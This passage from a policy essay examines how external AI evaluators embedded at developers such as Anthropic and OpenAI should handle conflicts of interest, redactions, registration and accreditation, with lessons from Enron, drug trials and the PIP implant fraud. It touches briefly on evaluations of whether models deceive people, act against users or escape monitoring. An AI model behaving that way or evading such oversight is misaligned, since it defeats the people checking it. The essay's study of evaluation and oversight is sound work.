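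Under Transluce's terms, disputes about access go first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take a concern to the committee directly. These routes are useful in a dispute over a missing document. They would help less if OpenAI decided against the fuller assessment in 2027, because the parties have not settled the assessment's details.

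A right to stay would not give evaluators the power to stop a release either. Ziegler told CNBC, which 凤凰网 cited, that evaluators have no veto but can find a risk that the developer missed and force it to make an informed decision. For most AI evaluators, that is a realistic aim until a law gives them more power.

### Rules on shares, jobs and friendships

Shares are the easiest tie to deal with. An embedded evaluator should hold no shares or options in the developer, and neither should their spouse or dependent children. But former employees of a private company may be unable to sell their shares when they want to. They could evaluate a different developer until they can sell, although they might then gain from findings that hurt their former employer's competitor.

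Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and audit roles. OpenAI has included conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in its protocols for embedded assessors. American law bars a senior bank examiner from taking paid work with a bank for one year after leaving if they were responsible for examining it for at least two of their last 12 months in the job. A similar rule stops an audit firm from auditing a listed company if a member of the audit team became the company's chief executive or finance chief within the past year.

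A one-year ban doesn't cover the months before the move, when the credit analysts inflated their ratings. As soon as evaluators discuss a job with the developer, they should tell their employer and stop working on that developer's systems, as US government officials must. If an evaluator does join the developer, a colleague can repeat part of the evaluator's work from the previous year. Since the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, American rating agencies have had to do this kind of review when an analyst joins a company that the analyst recently rated.

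Friendships are harder to regulate. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and that the accountant's managers should have no such ties either. He suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. The essay is hostile and gives no example of a finding that METR softened for a friend. The proposal is still good, because an outside review could clear METR as well as expose problems.

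A workable rule could require evaluators to stay off any assessment of a developer that employs their partner, a close relative, a housemate or a recent ex-partner. They would report close friendships to somebody at their own organisation, who could give them a different part of the work. The public would not need names, only the number of people on each team who had declared a tie and the number who had stepped aside. Embedded evaluators could also turn down invitations to the developer's parties and retreats but still eat lunch with its staff.

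### Rotation and the shortage of experts

Rotating evaluators limits familiarity but wastes some of what they have learned. Suppose it takes three months to understand how a developer trains and monitors its models. An evaluator who stays one year spends a quarter of that time learning, while one who stays three years spends a twelfth. A six-week pilot would end before the evaluator had finished learning, unless it covered a much smaller subject.

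Losing too many experienced people at once can weaken oversight. In 2012, traders in JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office lost about $6 billion. The Federal Reserve's inspector general reported in 2014 that the New York Fed had identified risks in that office years earlier but had not carried out the examinations its staff planned or recommended. A reorganisation in 2011 had brought in many new supervisors, and their predecessors took much of the team's knowledge of the office with them.

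Staggered postings avoid this. If a team of six replaces two people a year, everybody stays for three years, and four people who know the developer remain to teach the newcomers. The lead evaluator might also need a fixed limit. Lead partners on the audits of American listed companies have to hand over after five years, but AI companies change so quickly that three years is probably long enough.

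Every rule shrinks the pool of people who may do the work. The field has a few hundred specialists. Suppose there are 300, and half have the skills for embedded work. The six companies that signed the White House Accord would need 36 of these 150 people to have a team of six each. If a strict rule excluded anyone with a recent job, shares or a close personal tie at any leading developer, and 60% had such ties, 60 people would be left. That would leave only 24 in reserve, too few to replace all the teams at once. If the rule counted only ties to the developer under evaluation, and 15% had ties to each company, about 127 people would be eligible at each.

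The narrower rule is therefore more practical for now, with ties to competitors disclosed in the report. It should still be strict about shares and about jobs with the developer, because these create the largest personal stakes. Social ties will be common while the field is small, and banning them all would mostly exclude the people who know what to look for.

Evaluators can also recruit from outside the AI field. Some of the work inside a developer calls for an experienced investigator more than an AI researcher, such as checking whether staff followed a procedure or whether a manager closed an alert too early. Auditors, accident investigators and former nuclear inspectors could do this work, and few of them have friends at Anthropic or OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations without all the necessary skills form consortia or hire subcontractors. A team could pair an AI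 researcher who understands the model with an investigator from another industry, and have both sign the findings.

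## Agree what the evaluator may publish

An evaluator who works carefully inside a developer and writes an honest report can still leave the public misinformed if the developer controls which parts are published. Suppose the evaluator finds ten pieces of evidence about a model, six suggesting that it is dangerous and four that it is safe. The developer removes four of the six, saying they contain trade secrets. Readers then see four reassuring findings and two worrying ones, even though every sentence they read is true and the trade secrets may be genuine.

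Evaluators should settle the publication terms before they start testing. Once an evaluator has found something bad, the developer knows what it wants to remove and has little reason to give up the power to remove it.

### How drug companies controlled publication

Medicine has long experience with deciding what evaluators may publish, because drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products. In the late 1980s the maker of Synthroid, a thyroid drug, paid Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare it with cheaper versions. The contract barred her from publishing without the company's written consent. She found the cheaper versions were equivalent. The company disputed her methods, and in January 1995 she withdrew her paper from the medical journal JAMA shortly before it was due to appear. JAMA published it in April 1997.

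*Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials* (Gøtzsche et al., 2006) found that 40 of 44 protocols for company trials approved in Denmark in 1994 and 1995 limited the researchers' right to publish. In 22 of them, the company owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the published articles mentioned these limits.

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) compared journal articles on 12 antidepressants with FDA files on 74 trials. The FDA considered 38 trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. Of the other 36, journals published three as negative and 11 in a way that made them look positive, and did not publish the remaining 22. A doctor who relied on the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when about half had.

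*Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Andreas Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, examined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Their methods were no worse by the usual measures, so checking each study for mistakes would not have revealed the problem. Control over publication is only part of the explanation, since companies may also test more promising drugs or compare them with weak alternatives.

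### The clauses of a publication agreement

None of the three AI evaluators compared here has terms as strict as Dong's. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that METR can publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. Transluce has editorial control of its report on OpenAI. The powers that developers keep vary by agreement.

| Clause | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
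|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer may remove | any non-public information | confidential information | intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator may disclose about limits | whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether findings depended on it | the conditions and limits of its work | whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| What employees tell the evaluator | METR published unnamed employees' accounts | needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence | talks with staff are not among the listed forms of access |

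A developer that reads a report before publication can correct mistakes and point out confidential information, but being asked for comments can turn into being asked for approval. In its pilot with four companies, METR sent them a draft one week before publication and told them it was not asking for permission. It then made minor corrections and added some information from the companies.

Anthropic had more power over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October under older terms. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. An evaluator can let readers check what a developer's comments changed. For example, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it published both its original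 review and an updated one, and explained the differences.

**Grounds for redaction.** METR wrote in November that Anthropic could remove anything non-public from its assessment. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator goes inside to see is non-public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) described a narrower power over certain sensitive findings. A tighter clause would list what the developer may remove, such as instructions that would help an attacker, details of model design and personal data. It would also require a written reason for each removal and exclude embarrassment as grounds.

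**Time limits.** METR finished its work at Anthropic on 29 October and published a week later. OpenAI can ask its four assessors to delay publication. Universities commonly give drug companies a month or two to comment on a paper, and more time if they need to file a patent. AI companies release new models every few months, so the same delay could make a warning useless. Two weeks is probably enough for most reports, provided the evaluator may publish if the developer has not replied by then.

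**The right to disclose a removal.** The evaluator should be free to say "the developer removed evidence that mattered to our conclusions", which reveals no secret and stops readers from treating the report as complete. Listing what the developer removed is better still. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Sato, a METR staff member, listed the redactions in reply to a question on a public forum. They included details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato said the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions.

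Apollo appears to have used its right to explain the limits on its work before finishing it. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. This might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect them doing so. If Apollo later reports that it found no such behaviour, readers will know it may not have been able to look for it properly.

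**Staff conversations.** If an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that the company's monitoring misses some of its internal agents, Apollo can't publish this until it finds other evidence or OpenAI formally confirms it. The rule has some merit, because an employee may be mistaken and may speak more freely if Apollo won't publish every remark. But OpenAI has the least reason to confirm the most damaging statements, and it could keep one out of the report by not answering. A deadline for answering would help, as would a right to publish how many requests the developer refused or ignored.

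**Unreleased products.** Transluce will work with at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models. If it found that an internal model deceives people more often than the released ones, it could not tell the public. OpenAI understandably wants to keep unannounced products secret, but it could do that by letting Transluce publish the result without the model's name, size or release date.

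Transluce can appeal a redaction through the same steps as a dispute about access, ending with the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Everyone who decides these appeals belongs to OpenAI or its foundation. A referee chosen by both sides before the work begins could read the disputed passage in confidence and rule within a few days.

Transluce will give the same committee an unredacted version of its findings, so OpenAI's executives cannot hide a finding from those directors by removing it from the public version. The directors may still do nothing about it, and they have their own reasons to protect OpenAI. A regulator would be more detached, but it would need the legal authority to receive the report and staff who could understand it.

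### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment shows how several of these clauses work in practice. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and how much of any change was due to AI. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed Anthropic's staff about 15 times and examined data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

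Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the increase, perhaps 80%, but was very uncertain.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. From October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all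 developers, the figure was 1.4.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, and no other change in pace. The results from unreleased internal models make that explanation hard to sustain. Under Transluce's terms, METR could not have published those results.

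METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR did not give an exact percentage. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. Even if that is true of every redaction, the redactions may still be a serious problem, because METR was investigating what was speeding up AI research. Evidence that answers this question well is likely to be useful to a competitor. Redacting for the same reason would probably remove much less from a report on whether Anthropic's safeguards stop people from making biological weapons.

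Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and now its responsible scaling officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR thought readers had to rely on its judgement more than they should. This case was also easy in one respect, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, as Chan and Huamani (2026) noted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and investors may welcome news of rapid progress. Anthropic might remove more from a report of poor security at the company.

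### How to read a redacted report

The first thing to agree is a statement of who could remove material from the report, whether they did, and whether the conclusions depend on what they removed. A report without redactions is not necessarily more open. Jurkovic and colleagues' October review had none, but they had worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, so they had seen far less that Anthropic might want to remove.

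METR's assessment also has a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The table covers every redaction that mattered to the conclusions, except those METR describes elsewhere. Readers can use it to check how much of the support for each conclusion is public. METR warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed, so parts of the table are vague.

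| METR's conclusion | What a reader can check | What a reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Models are improving about twice as fast | the benchmark trend and how it changes under other assumptions | how far non-public evidence supports the estimate |
| AI is responsible for most of the increase | what some employees said about their work | how METR weighed AI against other causes |
| No bottleneck has appeared that would prevent further acceleration | little | the analysis of bottlenecks, which Anthropic removed |

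For the first conclusion, the public benchmark analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and METR's overall judgement, which also drew on secret evidence, was roughly 1.3 to 3. These ranges measure slightly different things, but they are close enough to suggest that the secret evidence did not greatly change the estimate of speed. The secret evidence matters more for the other two conclusions, about what caused the acceleration and whether it will continue. Someone who distrusts METR could therefore accept the first conclusion as plausible and suspend judgement on the third.

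Readers should also check what evidence the evaluator did not have. Anthropic could decline individual requests for data, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on scores from Anthropic. Readers should also be careful with striking figures. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. An engineer who writes code faster may still have to wait days for a training run.

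Finally, a reader can compare the developer's public account with the evaluator's. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, examined what Anthropic had told the public in August; METR had also seen the private version. The public version said AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from one of the main indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

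METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was arguably accurate in August, but it hid how close to the threshold Anthropic thought it was.

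METR also considered the published evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate, though it accepted the report's conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no". Much of the evidence was not public, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. Future contracts could include such a review, because the evaluator is often the only outsider who has seen both the published and unpublished versions.

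### Companies that leave without notice

Silent withdrawal can hide more than redaction because it can leave no report on the company at all. In METR's four-company pilot, a company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of non-public information about itself in the report.

Suppose ten companies join such an exercise and three have serious safety problems. If two of those three leave after learning what the evaluator has found, and nobody else does, the report will cover eight companies, one with a serious problem. The proportion falls from 30% to 12.5%, even if the evaluator describes all eight perfectly. Readers can't correct for this because they don't know that anyone left. In METR's case, they can't tell whether a fifth company joined and withdrew.

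The option of a silent exit can also affect companies that stay. If a harsh draft might drive a company out, the evaluator has a reason to soften it. METR offered the silent exit because it needed good relations with the companies, and it admitted that this need had also affected its judgement calls. It challenged relatively few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on safety or capability. It mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were left out without a note.

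METR stood by its conclusions and said that future assessments need clearer disclosure standards. It can reasonably argue that companies might not have joined a first pilot without an easy way to withdraw. It also deserves credit for admitting all this, which readers could not otherwise have known. But letting companies withdraw without telling the public is hard to justify once they have publicly promised to let evaluators in.

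Medicine dealt with a similar problem by making researchers register their trials. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that researchers did not register before enrolling patients. A 2007 American law also requires many trials to report their results in a public database, usually within a year. The registry entry remains even if a company stops the trial or dislikes its result, so outsiders can ask what happened.

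Registration seems to have helped. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin studied large heart-disease trials funded by an American government institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit in the main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register their trials and name that outcome in advance, only two of 25 did. Ordinary treatment had also improved, which made it harder for a new one to do better, so registration may not explain the whole fall.

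Rules on registration also need enforcement. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials due to report results under the American law. Only 41% met the one-year deadline, and 64% had reported by the time of the check.

A short public notice is enough to register an AI evaluation, if it gives the developer's name, the subject and the expected date of the report. If the developer pulled out, the evaluator would change the entry to "ended early by the developer". This would reveal no trade secrets. Registration would also make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient evaluator, and it would have shown readers of METR's pilot whether four or five companies had joined.

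### The case for secrecy and the case for evidence

Anthropic gives two reasons for not publishing everything about its safety work. Malicious people could use some of the information, and some of it, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. McCandlish defended the November redactions by saying that the details could show other developers how to go faster. This is partly a safety argument as well as a commercial one, because anyone who believes that AI is advancing too quickly has a reason not to publish details that would speed it up.

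Ajeya Cotra argued the opposite in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), published shortly before the November assessment. She works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She accepts that outsiders must trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they should see enough of the evidence to form their own views on hard scientific questions instead of having to trust the evaluators' judgement.

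Cotra expects three benefits. Developers would learn how their competitors handle practical problems such as monitoring, which they find hard to discuss privately for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from moving fast, could help set safety standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a developer to get away with hiring a friendly one. She concedes that evaluators cannot publish everything. METR's own report on the Hugging Face breach described its methods but left out its prompts and code.

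Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a possible compromise, in which evaluators publicly report whether a developer's specific safety claims are true or false. They could do this even if much of the evidence had to stay secret. Cotra doubts this is enough for now, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute and leave out important questions. Apollo's method would work for a claim such as "our monitoring covers every internal agent", but a verdict on "the risk is low" would depend on judgements that readers couldn't examine.

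The argument for secrecy is strongest for training methods and unfixed security weaknesses, and much weaker for evidence about how well safety measures work. A developer loses little if competitors learn that its monitoring missed one dangerous action in ten, and those competitors may find the same fault in their own systems. Reports like METR's are the hard cases because most of the evidence about risk is also commercially valuable.

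In those cases, deep access with redactions is better than shallow access without them. METR's November assessment gave the public more information than its October review, even after Anthropic's cuts. Mowshowitz reaches a similar view and would accept the redactions if there would be no report without them. He also suggests that Congress obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary. But heavy redaction removes Cotra's third benefit, because a careless evaluator and a careful one can publish the same conclusion if neither may show its evidence.

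Redactions could also expire. A training detail that is valuable to a competitor in November 2026 may be worth little a year later, when the models it concerns are out of date. A contract could let the evaluator restore each removed passage after 12 months unless the developer gave a new reason for keeping it secret. Outsiders would see the evidence too late to affect the original decision, but they could still judge whether the evaluator had been right and whether the developer had needed to remove the evidence.

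## Set rules for evaluators and enforce them

An evaluator that is free to publish bad news can still do poor work. Readers seldom have the evidence to notice, and the organisation being evaluated has no reason to complain about a lenient report. Somebody else therefore has to check evaluators and be able to punish those that do poor work. In both company auditing and medical devices, the checks on evaluators were weak until scandals forced a change.

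### Enron's auditor

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. The non-audit work more than doubled the fees Andersen could lose by upsetting Enron. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, so it was sometimes checking its own work.

In February 2001 Andersen's senior partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They knew its accounting was aggressive, but one partner noted that the fees could reach $100 million a year, and they decided to keep Enron. The next month, after Enron complained about Carl Bass, Andersen took him off the account. Bass was an in-house accounting expert who had objected to some of Enron's transactions. Enron filed for bankruptcy in December. The Supreme Court overturned Andersen's conviction for obstructing justice in 2005, but by then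 the firm had lost its clients and nearly all its staff.

American accountants had mostly policed themselves until then. Every three years, each large firm had to let another large firm review its quality controls. Deloitte reviewed Andersen in 2001 without looking at the Enron audit, and concluded that Andersen's controls gave reasonable assurance of good work. No large firm had failed such a review since the programme began in the 1970s, perhaps because each reviewer knew that a competitor would soon review it. Elon Musk has suggested that AI laboratories review each other's models, which would recreate this problem.

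### What Sarbanes–Oxley changed

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 bars auditors of listed companies from selling those clients certain services, including bookkeeping, the design of financial computer systems, internal auditing and legal work. They may still sell tax advice if the client's audit committee approves. The Act also introduced the rules on appointment by the board, five-year limits for lead partners and a one-year wait before senior jobs with a client.

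It also set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An audit firm must register with the board before it can audit a listed company. The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors choose audits that seem likely to contain mistakes, read the files and publish what they find without naming the client. Criticism of a firm's overall quality controls stays secret if the firm fixes the problem within 12 months, which gives the firm a reason to act quickly.

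The evidence for inspection is fairly good. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and that these firms had worse records than those that stayed. When their clients moved to new auditors, the new auditors were more likely than the previous ones to warn that a company might not survive the year.

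Some foreign governments did not let the board inspect the auditors of companies that list their shares in the United States. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Phillip Lamoreaux, 2016) compares these auditors with those the board could inspect. The auditors open to inspection gave more warnings about companies' survival and reported more weaknesses in the companies' controls. Neither study measured accuracy directly, and an auditor afraid of inspectors might issue some unnecessary warnings.

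Studies of rotating audit partners have had mixed results. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found that Chinese auditors corrected more errors in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation, and again in the successor's first year. The departing partners may have worked harder because they knew someone else would soon read their files. But Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021), using data from the American audit board, found no evidence that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that a new partner improved them.

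The ban on consulting has the least evidence behind it, even though Enron made it seem the most obvious remedy. William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz (2004) compared companies that later had to correct their accounts with similar companies that did not. Paying auditors higher fees for designing computer systems or for internal auditing was not significantly associated with corrections. Companies that bought tax advice from their auditors had fewer corrections. This does not prove that consulting is harmless, since regulators discover only some false accounts. The ban also makes auditors appear more independent, which the study did not measure.

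### The auditors' inspector in 2026

In 2024, inspectors still found that about 39% of the audits they examined lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion, down from 46% the year before. The figure for the four largest firms was 20%. Typical audits are probably better, because inspectors choose riskier ones to examine.

Between 2015 and 2017, the board failed to keep its own inspection plans secret, and KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits chosen for inspection. Some of the information came from former board employees whom KPMG had hired, and some from a current employee who wanted a job there. With the lists, KPMG could review and improve the files before the inspectors arrived. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. An inspector of AI evaluators would need the same rules on job offers as the evaluators, and would have to keep secret which reports it planned to inspect.

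Politicians can also weaken an inspector. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and moved its work to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in a budget bill, so the board survived. Its chair resigned that July at the request of the SEC's chairman, and the SEC replaced most of the other members in early 2026. The board's 2026 budget is about $362 million, roughly 9% less than in 2025. The levy on listed companies protects the board from audit firms that might withhold money, but the SEC still approves its budget and appoints its members.

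### The PIP breast implants

In the European Union, makers of riskier medical devices must obtain a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation designated by a member state. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company separate from TÜV SÜD. For most of the 2000s, PIP filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. About 300,000 women worldwide received its implants.

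TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors came. The inspectors never tested an implant or examined the company's business records, where they might have seen that PIP was buying far too little medical gel. French health officials discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported ruptured implants. A French court later sent PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to prison for fraud.

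Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland, and the German courts asked the EU's Court of Justice what a notified body had to do. The court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, they had to take all necessary steps to find out. A notified body that never tests devices or examines records is unlikely to find such evidence.

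Schmitt lost her case, but in 2020 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a notified body can in principle be liable for negligent inspections. The following year, appeal courts in Aix-en-Provence and Paris found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. TÜV Rheinland has maintained that PIP deceived it too and that its job did not include testing the silicone. Both claims are plausible, but patients who saw the certificate could not have known how little it covered.

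### Fewer notified bodies and longer queues

The EU tightened its rules in 2013. Until then, each member state designated and supervised its own notified bodies, so one country could designate a body that another considered too weak. Under the new rules, experts from the European Commission and other member states joined the national authority in assessing each body. The Commission also told notified bodies to make unannounced visits. The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 made these visits compulsory at least once every five years and required every existing body to apply for a new designation.

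The weaker bodies disappeared, along with much of the capacity to certify devices. The EU had about 80 notified bodies for medical devices in 2012 and fewer than 60 by the time the new regulation became law. When the regulation began to apply in May 2021, only about 20 had obtained the new designation. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications for certificates under the new rules, and the notified bodies had issued 1,990. A certificate commonly took 13 to 18 months. Doctors warned that manufacturers would stop selling some devices for rare conditions rather than wait. In March 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for existing devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. By 2025 the number of notified bodies had recovered to about 50.

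Stricter designation explains only part of the queue. The regulation also required more clinical evidence and made manufacturers of existing devices apply again. But lawmakers could have avoided increasing the work at the same time as they reduced the number of organisations allowed to do it.

### Rules that AI evaluators have written

The White House wants AI companies to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, but nobody has to qualify before calling themselves an AI auditor. Evaluators and developers wrote most of the existing rules for themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", which lets each developer decide when they are appropriate.

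The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum terms for independence, access and transparency in evaluations. An evaluator and a developer can write these terms into their contract, so the evaluator does not have to negotiate each one with a much richer company. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters.

The Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), lists five conditions. It appeared on 18 September, six days after Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and staff of several evaluation organisations.

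Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. No frontier developer should own them, govern them or do other significant business with them, and their pay should not depend on their findings. A developer should give access to several organisations with different expertise and encourage them to report where they disagree with each other or with the developer's staff.

Evaluators should also be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak to the developer's board without anyone filtering the message. Developers may redact reports only through a process with a time limit, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security or public safety.

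The fourth condition protects evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits, for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions. Under this condition, their funding should also continue after a bad report. Finally, evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with relevant staff.

The arrangements that developers announced afterwards meet some of these conditions.

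| Condition | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | no cash from AI companies, but free use of models | varies; Anthropic has invested in Goodfire |
| Several evaluators | Accenture as well, with others under discussion | yes, each with its own subject |
| Limits on redaction | Anthropic may remove anything non-public | OpenAI may remove confidential information |
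| Protection from retaliation | no guaranteed period of access | short pilots that OpenAI need not renew |
| Access like a senior employee's | roughly | no |

Accenture fails the condition on independence because of its other business with Anthropic. Most other cases are harder to judge. For example, reasonable people could disagree about whether METR's free tokens make it less than "meaningfully independent". The letter does not specify who would settle such a disagreement, although its signatories want someone to standardise, codify and enforce conditions like these.

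Evaluators' own codes have the same weakness. In *Our Norms*, Apollo Research commits to refusing work that would lead to a misrepresentation of its research, and to sharing sensitive information with as few people as practical. These are good rules, but only Apollo can check whether it follows them. The large audit firms also had codes of ethics before the accounting scandals that led to US reforms in 2002.

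### An auditor of AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want a body modelled on the PCAOB. It would be a nonprofit so that it could move faster than a government agency, but the government would give final approval to its standards. It could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation. They also propose a separate accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for specialties, so an evaluator might qualify to test biological risks but not to review a company's security. Until such a body exists, they want companies, donors and insurers to fund published reviews of auditors' work.

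Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much an audit can establish. At AAL-1, the lowest level, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and mostly reach conclusions about one system. This matches the best current practice. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

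The two highest levels are not yet feasible. An auditor at AAL-4 could rule out any significant deception by the company. TÜV Rheinland's certificates gave no such assurance, because its inspectors saw only what PIP chose to show them. Hospitals would have learned from a label on the certificate that nobody had looked for fraud, though the label would not have exposed it.

Brundage and colleagues also propose that each audit state the assumptions it depends on, and that its findings lapse automatically when those assumptions stop being true, for example after a major change to the model. A developer could then no longer cite an old audit as evidence about a new system. The rule would also make it easier to hold evaluators to account, because it separates mistakes from findings that were right when they were made.

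AI evaluators are harder to inspect than accountants. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* explains that an AI model can give different answers to the same question because its version or settings have changed, or by chance. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in 2% of test runs. A competent evaluator who runs the test 50 times has a 36% chance of missing the problem, while one who runs it 200 times has about a 2% chance. If a second evaluator later finds the problem, the first was not necessarily lenient or careless. An inspector should therefore check whether the evaluator ran enough tests on the right version, not only whether it reached the right conclusion.

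Fathom also points out that the access an evaluator receives shapes its whole method. An inspector who found a weak evaluation would have to establish whether the evaluator chose the weak method or was forced into it by the developer's limits on access. Evaluators could help by keeping a dated record of the access they requested and what the developer refused.

Many of the people who worked on the proposal have a stake in it, including staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, all of which would probably qualify for accreditation. Their experience makes the proposal more practical, but their stake is a reason to give people from outside the field a majority on any body that sets the standards. Congress did this with the PCAOB by allowing only two of its five members to be certified accountants.

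### What the law already requires

Under the EU's AI Act, notified bodies assess some high-risk AI systems, such as certain systems that identify people by their faces. Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the company whose system it assesses, of that company's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not take part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, though the body may use such a system for its own operations. They also may not do anything that could compromise their judgement, such as consulting. The body must carry liability insurance unless the state accepts liability, and it must have enough in-house expertise to judge any work it subcontracts.

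Article 31 is stricter than AEF-1 on ties to competitors, but it lets the company choose and pay the notified body, as PIP did. It also does not apply to the people who test general-purpose models such as Claude or GPT for catastrophic risks.

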